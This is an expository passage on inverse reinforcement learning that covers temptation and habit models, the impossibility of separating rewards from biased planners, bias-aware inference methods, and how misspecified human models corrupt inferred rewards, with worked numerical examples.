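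The two systems also discount the future differently. Let $\psi$ be 2.5, with a discount factor of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2. When choosing what to eat now, the dieter takes the doughnut, because its value of −1 is higher than the kale's −1.5. When choosing today what to eat tomorrow, the dieter takes the kale, because its value of 0.99 − 2.5 × 0.6 = −0.51 is higher than the doughnut's −0.99. Someone who orders kale for tomorrow and eats a doughnut today isn't behaving like a rational agent with a single reward function and a single discount factor.

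The paper then placed such an agent in a grid containing a doughnut and a kale smoothie, with $\psi$ raised to 5. When the agent started far from the doughnut, it took a detour to avoid temptation, but when it started close, it ate the doughnut. A standard inverse method, given many recorded paths and the true discount factors, inferred that the agent liked doughnuts, because otherwise it would never have eaten one. An assistant relying on this result would offer a doughnut to a person who, by system 2's standards, would be better off with nothing. The two-system method correctly inferred that only system 1 liked doughnuts.

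It succeeded because it had the right model of how the systems interact. The paper considers a "naive" system 1, which expects to get its way in future, and a "sophisticated" one, which knows that system 2 will sometimes overrule it. Fitting the naive model to a sophisticated agent gave wrong answers, much like those of the standard method. Fitting the sophisticated model to a naive agent at least got the order of the preferences right. The paper does not settle which model describes people better.

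The method also depends on the systems having different discount factors. If they had the same one, the agent would behave exactly like a rational agent with the single reward function

$$r(s,a) = r_2(s,a) + \psi\, r_1(s,a).$$

For a sophisticated system 1, this follows from the paper's formula for what the agent maximises. For a naive one, the cost of self-control is the same expression plus a potential-shaping term, which doesn't affect behaviour. With $\psi$ at 5, a dieter with two equally patient systems acts like someone who simply values the doughnut at 4 and the kale at 1. An observer could not tell from any record of the dieter's choices that there were two systems, or which one wanted the doughnut. Evidence of conflict comes from detours, commitments and changes of mind, so an observer needs to see the agent choose both in advance and on the spot.

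Even then, choices don't show which system's reward is the person's true utility. The paper assumes it is system 2's. That's plausible for a dieter, but less so for someone whose deliberate plans come from an eating disorder or from fear of what others will think.

Habit in the psychologists' sense is a further complication, which the paper's system 1 does not capture because it still pursues a reward. If the doughnuts lost their taste, that reward would fall and the agent would stop eating them, whereas an agent acting from habit would continue. The paper suggests that system 1 could instead learn slowly from experience, as the Q-learning rat does, but leaves this to future work. To separate habit from preference, an observer would need a model of how old rewards continue to affect present behaviour, and data from before and after a known change in the outcome's value.

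### Liking as an early estimate

If pleasure doesn't determine what an animal pursues in the end, it is puzzling that animals feel any. Dayan proposes that liking helps them learn. An animal benefits from the nutrients in its food, but digestion takes a long time, so by the time the benefit arrives it's hard to tell which meal deserves the credit. Taste provides an immediate guess. On this view, liking works as potential shaping, and the prediction error becomes

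$$\delta = r + \big[\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + V(s') - V(s),$$

where $r$ is the nutritional reward and $\Phi$ is the benefit that the taste leads the animal to expect. There is no discounting in this version. The term in square brackets is the immediate hedonic signal. It is positive when the animal tastes something sweet, and negative when the expectation expires.

Dayan simulated three foods. One was bland but nutritious, with a potential of 0 and a nutritional reward of 2. Another was very sweet but not nutritious, with a potential of 2 and a reward of 0. The third had 1 of each. The simulated animal quickly came to value the sweet food with no nutrition, then gradually came to value it less as digestion brought no reward. It learned slowly about the bland food but ended up valuing it most. For the food whose sweetness matched its nutrition, it learned the right value quickly and kept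 it.

By the end, the learned values are 2 for the bland food, 1 for the intermediate one and 0 for the sweet one. An inverse method would recover these values as rewards from the animal's settled choices, but their order is the reverse of how much the animal likes each taste. This follows from the usual result about potential shaping, because liking adds 2 when the animal tastes the sweet food and subtracts 2 later, which does not change the total. Dayan compares liking to a loan that the processes behind wanting have to repay.

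Watching the animal while it learns doesn't tell an observer whether it likes the sweet food, because, as Dayan notes, an animal without any shaping, whose learned values started out equal to the potentials, would learn in exactly the same way. The food's brief popularity shows that something made it attractive before its effects were known, but that could be because sweetness is pleasant or because the animal was born expecting sweet things to be nourishing.

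The best evidence for the proposal comes from experiments that separate taste from nutrition. An animal licks one liquid while a tube delivers another to its stomach. Over time, how much it consumes and what it seeks out depend mainly on what reaches the gut, and the gut signals to the dopamine system through the vagus nerve. Learning about a food's nutrients changes how much the animal wants the food much more than how pleasant it tastes. In one experiment, sucrose and sucralose, a sweetener without calories, released the same amount of dopamine in the ventral striatum, as we would expect if sweetness alone can produce a prediction error.

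However, as far as Dayan knew, nobody had run the experiment with three foods. Studies also disagree about which dopamine pathways carry the signals from the gut. For the loan to be repaid correctly, the brain would have to keep track of each taste until digestion ended, but animals given nutritious and useless pellets less than two minutes apart often confuse their effects. In a simulation where the potential faded too early, the animal's valuation of food rose, dipped and then recovered, so imperfect shaping can affect behaviour for a long time even if the effect eventually disappears.

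If we take the proposal's equation literally, the hedonic signals from every meal add up to zero, however delicious the meal, because the potential is zero both before eating and after digestion. Either the later negative signal is unpleasant and most people don't notice, or pleasure corresponds only to the positive part of the signal. In the second case, a life could contain a great deal of pleasure that settled choices don't reflect.

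The proposal also does not explain attraction to the shock rod, which is unpleasant to touch and brings no later benefit. Dayan acknowledges that some procedures can make animals strongly want things they persistently dislike. The account describes how liking and wanting normally work together, so a different explanation is needed for why they sometimes diverge permanently.

What an animal likes or dislikes can also have a lasting effect on its behaviour if it stops the animal from learning. An animal that falls ill after a meal may come to find the food disgusting, even if the food did not cause the illness. It may then never eat enough of the food to discover the mistake. An observer who watched it refuse the food for years could correctly infer that it disliked the food, but would be mistaken to conclude that the food was bad for it.

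## When the agent's rationality is also unknown

Models of habit and temptation can correct an observer's mistakes only if the observer knows how the agent departs from rationality. Often nobody knows this, so the observer has to use the same behaviour to infer both what the agent wants and how well the agent pursues it.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can still learn when the agent's rationality is unknown. They split the agent into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. An optimal agent's planner returns the best policy for any reward function, while an impulsive agent's planner often returns a worse one. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly and looks for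 a pair $(p, R)$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

Every reward function $R$ belongs to a planner-reward pair $(p, R)$ that fits the observed policy $\pi$, because $p$ can be the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose a rat can press a lever or groom, and prefers one of the two. A planner has to specify what the rat does in either case, so there are four possible planners:

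| Planner | If the rat prefers pressing | If the rat prefers grooming |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Presses | Grooms |
| Anti-rational | Grooms | Presses |
| Always presses | Presses | Presses |
| Always grooms | Grooms | Grooms |

Four planners and two preferences make eight pairs. If the rat presses, four pairs remain, two in which it prefers pressing and two in which it prefers grooming. An observer who initially considered all eight pairs equally likely has learned nothing about what the rat prefers.

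### The sign flip and three degenerate pairs

For any planner $p$, Armstrong and Mindermann define its negative by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. The negative planner does with a reward function what the original would do with the opposite one. It follows that

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R),$$

so if $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, $(-p, -R)$ does too. In the table, the rational rat that prefers pressing and the anti-rational one that prefers grooming are such a pair. The sign flip therefore works for any planner, however biased, and not only for optimal and noisily rational agents.

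Watching the rat in more settings doesn't help, because the equation holds in all of them. Even an exit option, which can help locate the zero point of a rational agent's rewards, is uninformative here. If leaving is worth 0, a rational rat whose life in the box is worth 10 stays, and so does an anti-rational rat whose life there is worth −10, because it picks the worse option.

Three other pairs fit any policy that takes one action per state:

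- An *indifferent* planner returns the observed policy whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere. The rat presses by reflex, and nothing matters to it.
- A *greedy* planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the rat does in each state and 0 for anything else. The rat presses because it likes pressing.
- An *anti-greedy* planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the rat does and 0 for anything else. The rat presses because it always does what it likes least.

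Keepers who believed any of the three accounts would predict the rat's behaviour in the box perfectly, but would treat it differently. One who believed the indifferent account would see no reason to do anything for the rat. One who believed the greedy account would leave the lever in place but might stop refilling the pellets, and one who believed the anti-greedy account would take the lever away.

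### How much an assistant could lose

Suppose an assistant has to act for the rat without knowing its reward function. The assistant's *regret* is the gap between the best total reward the rat could have had and the total it gets. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for systems that see a corrupted version of their reward. Whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible.

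The sign flip provides a short proof. Let $V_R^{\pi}$ be the total that the assistant's policy $\pi$ earns under $R$. Under $-R$, the best possible total is minus the lowest possible total under $R$. Adding the two regrets gives

$$\left(\max V_R - V_R^{\pi}\right) + \left(V_R^{\pi} - \min V_R\right) = \max V_R - \min V_R.$$

The right side is the regret of the worst policy under $R$. If we choose the $R$ that maximises it, at least one of the two regrets on the left must be half of it or more.

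For a single choice between two options, with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. An assistant that always picks the same option could incur that much. If it tosses a coin instead, its expected regret is at most 1, and no policy can guarantee less. So if every reward function remains possible after the assistant watches the rat, watching doesn't improve on a coin toss in the worst case.

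### Why simplicity doesn't break the tie

Results like these usually prompt little worry, because they treat absurd hypotheses on a par with sensible ones. Scientists exclude absurd hypotheses all the time by preferring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution was to argue that this doesn't work here. (A referee for the conference that published the paper, whose report appears in NeurIPS (2018), likewise thought that the regret bound added little to the work of Everitt and colleagues and that the result on simplicity was the important one.)

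They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This length depends on the programming language. In a language contrived so that the right pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair takes a million symbols, Occam's razor would work perfectly. The proof therefore assumes a "reasonable" language, in which a few operations need only short programs. They include:

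- applying a planner to a reward function to get a policy
- turning a policy into a planner that always returns it
- turning a policy into a reward for following it
- negating both the planner and the reward.

The language is *c-reasonable* if turning a pair into one of the three degenerate pairs, or into its own negative, never adds more than $c$ bits.

Suppose the shortest pair that fits a person's behaviour takes 1,000,000 bits and $c$ is 100. Applying its planner to its reward function gives the person's policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so none of them needs more than 1,000,100 bits. A sensible pair and its negative differ by at most 100 bits, since negating twice restores the original.

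A hundred bits is a large difference if each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, as it does in the usual formal version of Occam's razor. Even ten bits give odds of 1,024 to 1. The same referee asked for an upper limit on the constant in the submitted version, since the result means little if the constant is large. A defender of Occam's razor could say that the negated pair's two superfluous minus signs are reason enough to reject it.

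But which pair has the extra minus signs depends on the language. "Choose the option with the lowest cost" is as short as "choose the option with the highest reward", and control theorists often write their problems in terms of costs. A program that computes costs and picks the lowest describes a sensible agent. An observer who mistook the costs for rewards would get every sign wrong and couldn't detect the mistake from the program's length.

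Penalising running time as well as length doesn't help either. The indifferent planner takes about as long as the policy it copies. The greedy planner seems slower because it has to run the policy again to check the reward of each action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a planner that detects this kind of reward function and runs the policy only once. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

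### Could the simplest explanation still be the right one?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits. They conjecture that a sensible pair, meaning one that matches human judgements about rationality, is much more complex, and they support this with informal arguments.

A sensible pair has to describe human biases in great detail, including how they differ between situations. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so picking one sensible pair takes information that behaviour doesn't contain. They also point out that people have tried to explain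 human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple formula.

A good objection is that these arguments show only that a sensible pair is complex. The conjecture is that it is more complex than the shortest way of producing the behaviour, which could also be very complex. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might work through that person's actual goals and biases, in which case a degenerate pair would have to contain the sensible one. For example, "the rat wants nothing, but does whatever a hungry and easily distracted rat would do" is longer than "the rat is hungry and easily distracted". The long search for a formula isn't strong evidence for the conjecture either. The search for the laws of nature is also unfinished, and few people conclude from this that Occam's razor fails in physics.

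The best reply is that a sensible pair determines how far each of a person's decisions falls short of the best one. In the degenerate pairs, the shortfall is the same everywhere. A sensible pair therefore needs a longer description to specify the shortfalls, unless some short program can work them out from the behaviour. The objector can answer that the shortest program for the behaviour may already contain them. It is hard to see how either side could settle this, since no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given output.

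*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, explains why the comparison with physics is less reassuring than it looks. A theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity requires is needlessly complicated, but an engineer could use it just as well because it makes the same predictions. Two accounts of a rat's behaviour that make the same predictions may still lead its keeper to do opposite things.

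The objection doesn't remove the sign flip, because even if the sensible pair were the shortest of all, its negative would be nearly as short. But the commenter Veedrac argued that the result concerns only formal descriptions, and that a physical creature skilfully pursuing good outcomes might still be simpler than one skilfully bungling its pursuit of bad ones. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replied that an agent's preferences are an interpretation that an observer adopts for some purpose, not a fact about the agent. On this view, people find each other's preferences obvious because evolution gave them similar machinery for empathy, and a system without that machinery could know everything about human behaviour and conclude, without error, that people are always fully rational.

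Armstrong's reply is plausible if a reward function is only a device for explaining behaviour. It is much less plausible if reward means felt pleasure, because whether a rat is in pain doesn't depend on how anyone interprets its behaviour. In that case there is a right answer, and the sign flip shows only that behaviour alone isn't enough to find it.

Looking inside the agent may help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, which only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob is playing so confidently that he may well have it. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and, judging from the cards, expect to win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and, judging from his confidence, expect to lose. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. An observer who could read her thoughts as a program would see whether she estimates her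 chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad. But the parts of a brain aren't labelled, so the observer would first have to work out which part of the program represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner.

### Assuming rough competence

People often agree when they infer someone else's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, their term for assumptions about rewards and planners that aren't derived from observation. The most basic is that people are at least roughly competent at getting what they want. When someone leaves a bakery with bread, we assume they wanted bread, not that they hate it and failed to avoid it. Inverse reinforcement learning makes the same assumption whenever it treats an agent as optimal, or as noisily rational with a positive temperature.

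Assuming the agent is roughly competent rules out the sign flip, but it doesn't settle which actions are mistakes. A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and doesn't take heroin. They might prefer to drink less coffee but be unable to wake up without it. Or staying off heroin might be the mistake, since after trying it they would probably behave as though they wanted more. With a suitable planner, either account fits everything the person does.

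The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes Armstrong's proposal that people build the right assumptions and definitions into an AI system, which would then do most of the inferring. Researchers have tried several kinds of assumption.

### Specifying the biases

The most direct approach is to model a few known biases and estimate them together with the preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first as the delay grows, and then more slowly. If a reward $d$ days away counts for $1/(1+d)$ of its full value, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person prefers the $100. If both are 30 days further away, they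 are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the person prefers the $110. Once the 30 days have passed, the person switches to the $100.

The agents walk through a small grid of streets to find a place to eat. One sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. It can't simply have wanted a doughnut, because another branch of the shop was closer to where it started. A "naive" agent, which doesn't foresee temptation, would behave this way if it valued the cafe more, but not too much more, than the doughnut. A "sophisticated" agent with similar preferences takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the shop.

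In one test, the agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the cafe once, by the long route. A standard method inferred that it preferred doughnuts and treated the visit to the cafe as noise. The new model gave a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same three journeys, 54 per cent thought it preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split. In another test, the observer didn't know what the agent believed, so the agent might also have taken the long route to reach a noodle shop that it didn't know was closed. The model's three most plausible explanations were the same as people's.

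This approach works only because the model excludes anti-rational agents. Its noise parameter ranges from random choice to perfect maximisation, and no setting makes an agent prefer worse outcomes. Evans and colleagues also compared the model with human judgement rather than with known preferences. This suggests that the model includes some of the assumptions people make about each other, which could still be wrong.

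A known bias can even make inference easier. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of an agent near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational agent stays away from the hole regardless of which reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which it prefers. An optimistic agent ignores the danger and heads for the larger reward.

More recent work models what people attend to. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates biases in a person's attention from their actions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own level of rationality. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee might concentrate on keeping it upright and forget about the laptop underneath. A method with a single level of rationality would tend to infer that they don't care about the laptop. Under the 2026 method, the robot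 asks for new demonstrations focused on the neglected feature, and the method assumes that the person's rewards stay the same while their attention shifts.

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who assumed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

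### Learning the planner

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias by training a neural network to imitate the planner. One way to do this is to start with tasks whose rewards the observer already knows. Suppose we put a rat's favourite food behind the lever, so we know it prefers pressing, and it presses. Of the four planners in the table, only the rational one and the one that always presses fit this behaviour. If we then make grooming the better option and the rat grooms, only the rational planner is left, and we can use it to infer the rat's preferences in a new task. This requires the planner to stay the same from task to task. Shah and colleagues call that a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different areas of life.

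The other way is to assume that the agent is roughly competent. The network first learns to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusts its planner and the rewards together to fit the real agent's behaviour.

They tested both on 12 kinds of simulated agent in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards in seven of the squares. Some agents were optimal, some short-sighted, some overconfident or underconfident, and some discounted hyperbolically. Half of the 12 kinds also chose noisily. They scored each method by the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred rewards. In a separate test, they moved the walls and measured how well each method predicted the agent's next action.

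| Method | Average share of maximum reward | Actions predicted for the optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal agent | 67% | 61% |
| Assume a noisily rational agent | 80% | 60% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 90% | 62% |
| Learn both, starting near optimality | 86% | 64% |
| Learn both, starting from scratch | 3% | 72% |

For all 12 agents, the method that started from scratch predicted actions best but inferred almost worthless rewards. A researcher who judged the methods by their predictions would therefore have chosen the one least useful for helping the agent. We should expect this result if many pairs of planner and reward fit the same behaviour, because a good fit doesn't distinguish the right pair from the others.

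Learning the planner sacrificed some reward because the network planned only approximately. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact planning method that assumed an optimal agent. When the agent was optimal, this method collected 98 per cent of the maximum possible reward, compared with about 87 per cent for the network trained on known rewards. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the benefit of learning about biases. Their results support this for the six agents without noise, for whom the exact method always did best. For two of the noisy agents, though, it collected only 9 per cent, and over all 12 agents it averaged 72 per cent, well below either learned planner. All the agents were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how well the methods would work with human biases.

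A planner can also improve while the observer is watching. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who watches someone find out what they like, such as a viewer trying different genres of film. If the observer knows only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, they can find the best option simply by predicting at each step that the viewer's last choice was the best one. The total loss from following these predictions is at most slightly larger than the viewer's own. But no method can reliably recover the rewards of the other options, because a viewer who settles on thrillers may never show how much they dislike musicals.

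If the viewer's choices instead converge to a noisily rational policy with a known temperature, the observer can estimate the rewards from how often the viewer chooses each option. Suppose a viewer with a temperature of 1 picks thrillers over musicals half the time for the first 100 films and 90 per cent of the time afterwards. The true gap in reward is 2.2. After 200 films, the overall frequency is 70 per cent, which implies a gap of 0.8. After 10,000, it is 89.6 per cent, which implies a gap of 2.15. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such errors shrink on average, provided the observer knows the sum of the rewards, which fixes the additive constant.

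### Reading regret and surprise

Assumptions about people's reactions can also separate pairs with the same policy. *Normative assumptions* gives the example "stated regret is accurate" and extends it to other things people say. Suppose a café gives someone tea or coffee at random, and they look pleased with the tea and complain about the coffee. Under the extended assumption, they prefer tea. Without it, the complaint is just another action, and the person might love coffee but also like complaining about it.

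Even so, the person could be anti-rational. They might want to hide their preference for tea and be failing badly. To rule this out, the observer can let them choose the drink. If they keep choosing tea and saying that they like it, an observer who thinks they are anti-rational has to explain why they get what they want when they choose but fail whenever they try to hide it. Simplicity then gives some reason to prefer the explanation that they choose rationally and speak honestly, since it accounts for both kinds of behaviour.

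But the assumption isn't always true. A guest who praises a present from an elderly relative may be polite rather than pleased. The observer therefore needs to know when expressions of regret are sincere. A full list of exceptions could become as complicated as the biases it was supposed to replace.

Surprise is more useful for finding out what someone believed. In the closed noodle shop example, a person who stops at the door and looks puzzled probably expected it to be open, while one who walks past without a glance was more likely avoiding the doughnuts. But surprise doesn't show whether the outcome was welcome, so it can correct an observer's view of someone's beliefs without determining the sign of that person's rewards.

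### Rewards inferred from language models

Researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to language models. Developers commonly train a model on people's judgements of its answers, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and want to know what the training actually rewarded. *IR$^3$* (2026) compares the model after this training with a baseline model. It assumes that training multiplies the probability of each response by the exponential of its reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The reward of a response $\tau$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore

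$$R(x,\tau) = \log \frac{\pi_E(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_0(\tau \mid x)} + \log Z(x),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the baseline model, $\pi_E$ is the trained one and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. If training raises the probability of a polite answer from 1 to 4 per cent and lowers that of a rude one from 2 to 1 per cent, the polite answer's reward is higher by 2.1. The method doesn't need to calculate $Z(x)$. It trains a separate network to pick out the trained model's response from among several baseline ones, and $Z(x)$ cancels out of the comparison. The zero point for each prompt cancels out with it.

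The sign is less of a problem for a trained model than for a rat or a person, because developers already know a good deal about the planner before they look at any behaviour. They know their training algorithm was built to increase the reward. But this supports conclusions only about what the training favoured, and the model may not pursue the same thing in new situations.

*Learning from Failures* (2025) criticises earlier attempts to reconstruct such rewards for giving every comparison between responses the same weight, which left them with the usual ambiguity. Its method tries to reduce the ambiguity by identifying failures and learning from them too. This can distinguish rewards that make different predictions in those cases, but not a planner and reward from their negatives, which make the same predictions and therefore fail in the same cases.

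*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests using psychologists' models of how people infer goals as a benchmark for learned rewards, and varying the assumptions about how the agent thinks. If small changes in those assumptions change the inferred reward a lot, it is unreliable. If the reward stays the same, that is mildly reassuring, but the models might all share a false assumption.

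## What goes wrong when a system acts on the inferred reward

A system that acts for someone only needs to know enough about their reward function to rank the options it has. Whether an ambiguity in the inferred reward does harm therefore depends on what the system can change.

### Which ambiguities matter for which decisions

Suppose an automated keeper has inferred that a rat gets a reward of 5 per step with a lever and 2 without, but both numbers could be off by the same unknown constant. The constant is harmless if the keeper only has to decide whether to install the lever. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to use a reward function learned in one environment to choose actions in another. One of its proofs needs rewards that are never negative, so it adds the same constant to every reward. This doesn't change the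 best policy, because the process in that setting never ends.

The constant becomes decisive once the keeper can change how long something lasts. If the true rewards are 10 lower than the inferred ones, the rat gets −5 per step even with the lever, so a medicine that prolongs its life makes it worse off.

The constant can also matter when the keeper decides how many rats there will be. Suppose there is room for 10 rats with levers or 30 without, and the keeper adds up the inferred rewards of all the rats. The totals per step are 50 with levers and 60 without, so it chooses 30 rats. If the true reward is 1 lower per rat per step, the totals are 40 and 30, and it should have chosen 10. A keeper that maximised the average reward per rat would choose the levers in both cases, but whether to maximise the total or the average is a moral question, and observing the rats can't settle it.

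An unknown reward scale doesn't affect which option is best for one person, but it matters when an assistant has to weigh one person's interests against another's. Suppose Ana and Ben share a television. Ana's choices imply that she prefers thrillers to musicals by 2, and Ben's imply that he prefers musicals to thrillers by 3, each in units of their own temperature. An assistant that adds these up will choose a musical. But if Ana's temperature is twice Ben's, her preference is 4 in his units, and the assistant should have chosen a thriller.

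Potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps, does no harm in the environment where the observer watched the agent. Skalse and Abate give a simple example of how it can mislead a system that discounts differently. An agent can go straight from a start state to an end state, or it can make a detour through a third state. With some illustrative numbers, the rewards might be:

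| | Original rewards | Shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Going straight to the end | 1 | 1 |
| First step of the detour | 0 | −9 |
| Second step of the detour | 2 | 12 |
| Total for the detour at a discount factor of 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total for the detour at a discount factor of 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

An observer watching an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can't tell the two columns apart. A system that then plans with a discount factor of 0.8 will take the detour if it has learned the original rewards and go straight if it has learned the shaped ones. Skalse and Abate point out that researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, so this mismatch could easily happen.

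New transition probabilities cause similar trouble. Hao and colleagues mention drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track how a car should behave on city streets. The usual approach is to learn the reward function on the track and then plan with it in the city, so errors in the learned rewards carry over into the plan. Hao and colleagues solve both problems together, so that one major source of error cancels to a first approximation. But they first have to choose a normalisation. If it is wrong, both approaches can settle on the wrong policy as the data accumulate, and theirs may only reduce the error along the way.

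### When the behavioural model is wrong

Hao and colleagues also assume they know how the demonstrator chooses. In 2021, *Human irrationality* measured what happens when an observer gets this wrong. It simulated agents with various biases in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. Treating a biased agent as noisily rational could leave the observer worse off than ignoring the behaviour and keeping their initial beliefs.

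With the right model, though, a biased agent was often more informative than a rational one. In a driving simulation, the observer considered four possible reward functions that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, so the observer gained only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 units of information. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if it cared enough about speed. The observer gained 0.70 units from this driver, about as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question provides.

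This benefit depends on knowing about the short-sightedness, but the observer didn't always need to know exactly how strong it was. In many of the tests, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong amount still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a small error in the observer's model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the observer sees one pick. The person behaves exactly as the observer assumes, except that when a certain reward parameter is almost zero, they are vastly more likely to pick a number in a tiny band around the one the observer happened to see. If the band is narrow enough, the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from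 the model. The pick is still strong evidence that the parameter is almost zero, but the observer misses it.

Real people are unlikely to have a quirk at exactly the point where someone is looking. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition, called strong log-concavity, which excludes such quirks. Roughly, it means that as a reward parameter rises, an action that has started to lose favour can't regain it. They then prove that

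$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^{*} \rVert^{2} \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\, D,$$

where $\tilde{\theta}$ and $\theta^{*}$ are the inferred and true reward parameters, and $D$ measures how far the assumed policy is from the real one, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant $c$ is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to the parameters. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the squared error in the reward.

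Their experiments fit this pattern. In three grid worlds where the agent slipped in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time, they simulated people who underestimated the slipping or planned too short-sightedly. They also recorded ten real people trying to land a spacecraft on a pad in a game. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The observer had to infer the pad's position, and its error shrank as its model of the player moved from near-optimal play towards an imitation of the human players.

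These results are encouraging, but Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one set of reward parameters best fits the behaviour, and their experiments had only one unknown number. Later theorems show what can go wrong when many reward functions fit.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, use two standards for a good enough inference. The inferred reward function must either have the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, rank all policies in the same order. Their fuller analysis from 2024 establishes which mistakes about the agent are compatible with each standard, even with unlimited data:

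| Agent the observer assumes | Mistakes that keep the whole ranking right | Mistakes that keep the best policies right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Wrong temperature | Any mistake about the noise, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often |
| Maximal causal entropy | Wrong weight on unpredictability | No simple description |

A wrong temperature is tolerable because it only multiplies every inferred reward by the same positive number. The Boltzmann-rational model does better on the second column of mistakes. If a rat presses 60 per cent of the time, grooms 30 per cent and sleeps 10 per cent, an observer can misunderstand why it sometimes grooms and still correctly infer that pressing is best.

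If the discount factor or the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the reward inferred under any of the three models is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true reward on Skalse and Abate's scale, where 1 is the greatest possible distance between two reward functions. At a distance of 0.5, the inferred reward has little to do with the true one.

In another of their examples, an agent on a slippery floor that tries to go right moves straight right or along either of the two rightward diagonals, each a third of the time. Suppose it gets −1 for moving straight right, 2 for either diagonal, and the opposite rewards for moving left. Trying to go right then has an average reward of 1, so the agent tries to go right. An observer who thinks the floor is dry will infer that the agent likes moving straight right, when it actually dislikes it. On a less slippery floor, the diagonals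 would need larger rewards to produce the same mistake. If the observer knows that rewards don't depend on where the agent lands, this example is ruled out, and the model may be robust to some errors about the floor.

Small errors in the recorded behaviour can be just as misleading. At a temperature of 1, a rat that prefers pressing to grooming by 0.01 presses 50.25 per cent of the time, and one with the opposite preference presses 49.75 per cent of the time. An observer whose estimate is off by half a percentage point can get the preference backwards. Skalse and Abate accept that such weak preferences may be unlikely, but they prove that requiring the reward function to have a minimum size doesn't help, because shaping can make the rewards large without changing the behaviour. The mistake does little harm if the rat is almost indifferent. It could do a lot of harm if the rat cares strongly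 but chooses very noisily, which can produce the same behaviour because the pressing rate depends only on the size of the preference relative to the temperature.

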